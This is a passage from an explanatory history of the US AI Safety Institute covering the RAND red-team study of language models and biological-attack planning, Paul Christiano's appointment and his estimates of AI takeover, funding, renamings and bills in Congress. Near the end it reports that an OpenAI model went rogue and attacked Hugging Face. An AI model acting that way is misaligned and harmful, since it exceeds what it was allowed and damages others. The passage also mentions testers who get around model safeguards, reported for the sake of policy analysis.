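With only 12 teams, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point, so the results are compatible with a real improvement of roughly three-quarters of a point. Model A also refused many detailed questions, so its result partly reflects its safeguards. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that differences between the teams probably mattered more than access to a model.

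Three extra teams illustrate this. Two with little experience of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. A third, whose members were skilled at getting around models' safeguards, scored highest of all the teams, at 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success mainly to careful reading of published research. Only four experts scored its plan, without the formal discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

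Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND's public conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack might be an overstatement, because the study had tested only planning. The report itself was more careful. It covered models available in summer 2023, did not measure how far they were from being useful to attackers, and left out laboratory work.

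The final version partly met the lawmakers' objection about peer review. Mouton and colleagues named three peer reviewers, two of whom had positions at RAND, and thanked a Georgetown terrorism scholar for a detailed review. RAND ran the review itself, so the process was less independent than review by a journal. At least one error got through review, though it does not affect the experiment. The report gives 36 biological attacks out of 209,706 terrorist attacks as 0.0001 percent, when the correct figure is about 0.02 percent.

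The charge of secrecy is harder to settle. RAND did not name the two models, so other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same systems. It also withheld details that might help an attacker, which is hard to criticise. NIST would have faced the same problem with any group it paid to study biological weapons, even one chosen by competition.

In other respects the study was close to what the committee had asked for, with random assignment, a comparison group and a published scoring method. Mouton and colleagues cited the lawmakers' press release to explain why such methods were needed. The policy professional's complaint to Politico that people worried about existential risk used "no benchmarks" does not describe this study well.

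Matheny had encouraged RAND's work on AI and biological risks, and Alstott oversaw the research programme that included the study. Yet the study found no significant effect, which did not suit anyone who wanted to exaggerate the danger. One result cannot rule out bias in RAND's choice of topics, but it is evidence against the suspicion that RAND's funding determined its findings.

RAND's later work was more alarming. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued from examples that newer models could already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. Their paper was not a controlled trial, so it does not overturn the 2024 result, which applied only to much older models.

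### What became of the awards

No public record has come to light of the institute making either award, and the second group remains unidentified.

In 2024, NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint research centre on AI testing. The university said the money came through an existing NIST grant programme for measurement science. Nothing links this funding to the two awards planned in 2023.

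The letter may have stopped the awards, but the institute may not have been able to afford them anyway. In May 2024 Locascio told the House committee that NIST was spending $6 million on the whole institute, and that without more money it would be "very, very tough" to keep up its work, including research, according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*.

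## Who would run the institute, and who would pay for it?

The institute had only $6 million to spend in its first spring, so it depended heavily on the few people it could hire. In February 2024, Gina Raimondo filled its two top posts with people already in the government. On 16 April she named five more leaders, including Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher with ties to effective altruism.

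Christiano became head of AI safety. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and run tests of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, for capabilities that matter to national security. He would also help write guidance on running these tests and making the models safer.

### What Christiano brought to the job

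Christiano had led OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting models to do what people want. There he pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people pick the better of a model's answers and researchers train a second model to predict those choices. The researchers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. AI companies later used the method widely to turn language models into chatbots.

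Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. He also started a project to test companies' models from outside, which became part of METR, one of the consortium's members. His work at the institute would therefore be close to what he had begun at a nonprofit. His appointment gave the nonprofit world a more direct part in the government's testing than any written comment or consortium seat did.

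Of the other four, Mara Quintero Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, came from another part of the Commerce Department. Adam Russell, an anthropologist who had run research programmes for the defence and intelligence agencies, became chief vision officer. Mark Latonero, who had worked on the executive order at the White House, took charge of international engagement. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, would lead the institute's dealings with civil society, which gave policy groups a senior contact there.

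Christiano's appointment already needed defending when Axios reported it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, told Axios that the hire showed the department was serious about handling AI risks in a "sensible, neutral, and balanced way". Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, also praised Christiano. The praise was probably part of a planned launch, since the department had given Axios the news exclusively.

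### The reported staff revolt

In March 2024, before the department had announced anything, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign if Christiano got the job. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, a view that prioritizes humanity's long-term future, could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that the department had rushed the hiring through without telling anyone. Raimondo herself reportedly ordered the appointment.

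VentureBeat's story relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", whom it did not identify as NIST employees. It didn't say how many people were threatening to resign, so its account could fit either two unhappy scientists or a wider rebellion. The outlet had asked Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, for comment but had no replies when it published. Some staff were probably unhappy, but "revolt" is stronger than this evidence supports.

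Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only expert named in the story, took neither side completely. He said Christiano was "extremely qualified" for tasks the executive order had given NIST, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He also wrote on X that a quick hire should be celebrated because the order's deadlines required one.

But Kaushik understood why NIST scientists might be apprehensive. NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded", he said, and was now trying to evaluate hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. He thought the department's leaders had to make sure appointments fit NIST's mission and methods. If an appointment drove out NIST's best scientists, he hoped Raimondo would reconsider it.

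She went ahead with the appointment the following month. No resignation in protest seems to have become public. That does not disprove the story, since people can threaten to leave and then stay, or leave quietly.

### What he had said about catastrophe

Part of the controversy was about a podcast interview Christiano gave in April 2023. He said there was "maybe" up to a "50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reached human level, as Bove (2023) reported in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*. He also put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die at 10 to 20%.

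News reports could easily blur the two figures. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called Christiano an "AI 'doomer'" and opened with his prediction of a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity, although it quoted him further down. The 50% applied to the period after AI reached human level, and under "doom" he included outcomes other than mass death. In a fuller set of estimates from 2023, he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. He described all of these as rough guesses that changed from day to day.

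These are still very high numbers for someone in charge of a government's safety tests. A tester who expects disaster may choose tests that look for it, or read an ambiguous result as a warning. This risk was smaller at the institute because the department had asked Christiano to look for capabilities of concern to national security, and whether a model can help someone make a weapon does not depend on whether AI will one day seize power. His views mattered more in setting priorities, where critics of effective altruism already thought catastrophic risks got too much weight.

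Christiano stayed much longer than most of the institute's leaders. When the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board in September 2026, it said he was still a senior technical adviser at the institute. VentureBeat had described his original job as non-political, which may help explain how he stayed on under two presidents.

Christiano's new seat created a clearer conflict of interest than his ties to effective altruism had, because he would help oversee safety at OpenAI, whose models the government tests. He therefore agreed to recuse himself from all matters involving the company and from every model evaluation, which meant giving up the work the institute had hired him to do.

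By then he was more worried about the near future. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures cover short periods and a particular kind of disaster, so they cannot be compared directly with his 46%.

### The first $10 million

The institute opened without its own appropriation, so NIST had to fund it from elsewhere in its budget. On 5 January 2024, Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for $10 million to establish the institute, according to Young's *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024). The six House members led by Stevens and Obernolte made their matching request in February.

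In March, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that the 2024 spending bill contained "up to $10 million" for the institute, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding To Establish A U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. VentureBeat published its story about the threatened resignations the same day.

The sum and purpose match the senators' request, so their letter probably mattered. It is less clear whether any policy group was involved. The words "up to" also meant that the sum was a maximum, with no amount guaranteed.

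NIST then asked for much more money. In a letter that the Federation of American Scientists (2024) published in April, the signatories urged Congress to grant in full NIST's request for an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing in 2025. Axios put the request at $65 million for carrying out key parts of the executive order. The two figures seem to count different things, and neither was for the institute alone. The institute received $10 million for 2025, the same as the year before.

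By December 2024, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others were also pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). The companies had an obvious interest in a federal tester that could not compel them to do anything. Companies and policy groups wanted much the same from Congress on funding and permanence, so it would be hard to credit either with whatever Congress did.

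### The sceptics and the failed bills

By then Donald Trump had won the presidential election and had promised to repeal Biden's order. Ted Cruz, who had attacked the order as a plan to control speech, was about to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. JD Vance, the vice president-elect, had told a Senate hearing that too much regulation would help only established technology companies. Neither argument applies very well to an office that does voluntary testing, but both men would have influence over its future.

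Dean Ball, who studied AI policy at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, is harder to classify as an opponent of the institute. He wrote that "the AI safety movement" had put off many Republicans because they saw it as a progressive cause or another attempt at censorship by technology companies. He also thought a Republican administration could do focused work on major AI risks that a Democratic one could not. "There's a lot of Republicans who are fans of NIST," he told Bloomberg Government.

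Senator Rounds said that using NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services to the whole government. Two bills that would have given the institute a basis in law failed in the Congress that ended in January 2025. The House bill would have added an AI centre to the 2020 act, and the Senate bill was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Young and Cantwell later reintroduced. The institute therefore had no basis in law when the Trump administration began, despite support in both parties.

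### Cuts, a new name and three directors

Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office. The order had never mentioned the institute, so revoking it did not in itself abolish the institute. But NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to head the American National Standards Institute, and Kelly announced her departure in early February, according to Fortune (2025). The administration also left the institute's staff out of that month's AI summit in Paris.

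Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and described the institute as "gutted". Most of the cuts it listed were outside the institute, in NIST's semiconductor programme and among its postdoctoral researchers. The institute survived, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name.

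Congress again provided up to $10 million for the centre in 2026. The $55 million figure that is sometimes quoted covers all of NIST's AI work. The centre's allotment had stayed the same for three years, while the models it was supposed to test had become far more capable.

The agency also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns and pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The administration gave no detailed public explanation, so the reason is less certain than the dismissal. If the report is right, Burns was treated differently from Christiano, who had kept his job despite complaints about his links to a movement.

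Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In the meantime, Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, would also run the centre. He was still doing both jobs in November.

By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

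Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and an informal request may leave little written record, so the account rests on the word of two people, as the story about Christiano did.

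Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and the halt in publishing makes the critics' worry harder to dismiss, although the halt began before the reported request and may have another cause.

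### Will Congress make it permanent?

Supporters of the centre tried again in Congress in February 2026, when Young and Cantwell reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) collects endorsements of the bill from groups that often disagree about AI. The Center for Data Innovation, which usually favours light regulation, liked the bill's voluntary standards. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wanted models that people could trust, and asked Congress to follow the bill with laws on AI's effects on workers and families.

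Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association also backed the bill, although in 2024 he had criticised the institute's draft guidance on misuse. He said the British equivalent had ten times the staff and funding. The Associated Press later put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one.

In the House, Obernolte worked on two bills. He and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft "Great American AI Act" in June, which would authorize $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft, which is nearly 270 pages long, also covers much more contentious subjects. It would require large developers to report serious safety incidents and stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. Including the centre ties its future to a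 dispute over states' powers that has little to do with testing.

The House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's narrower bill, H.R. 9363, that month. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would have kept the initials it had at the time. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" for everything the bill would require. Roll Call reported that he offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much money the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

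The case for more money is largely about hiring. In July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's top science adviser, told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", because private companies pay far more to people who can test advanced models, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

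The White House's science adviser, the leading Democrat on the committee and a major AI company were all in favour, so the centre's weak position is hard to blame on open opposition. Congress had not acted. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon, and neither chamber appears to have voted since on making the centre permanent. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
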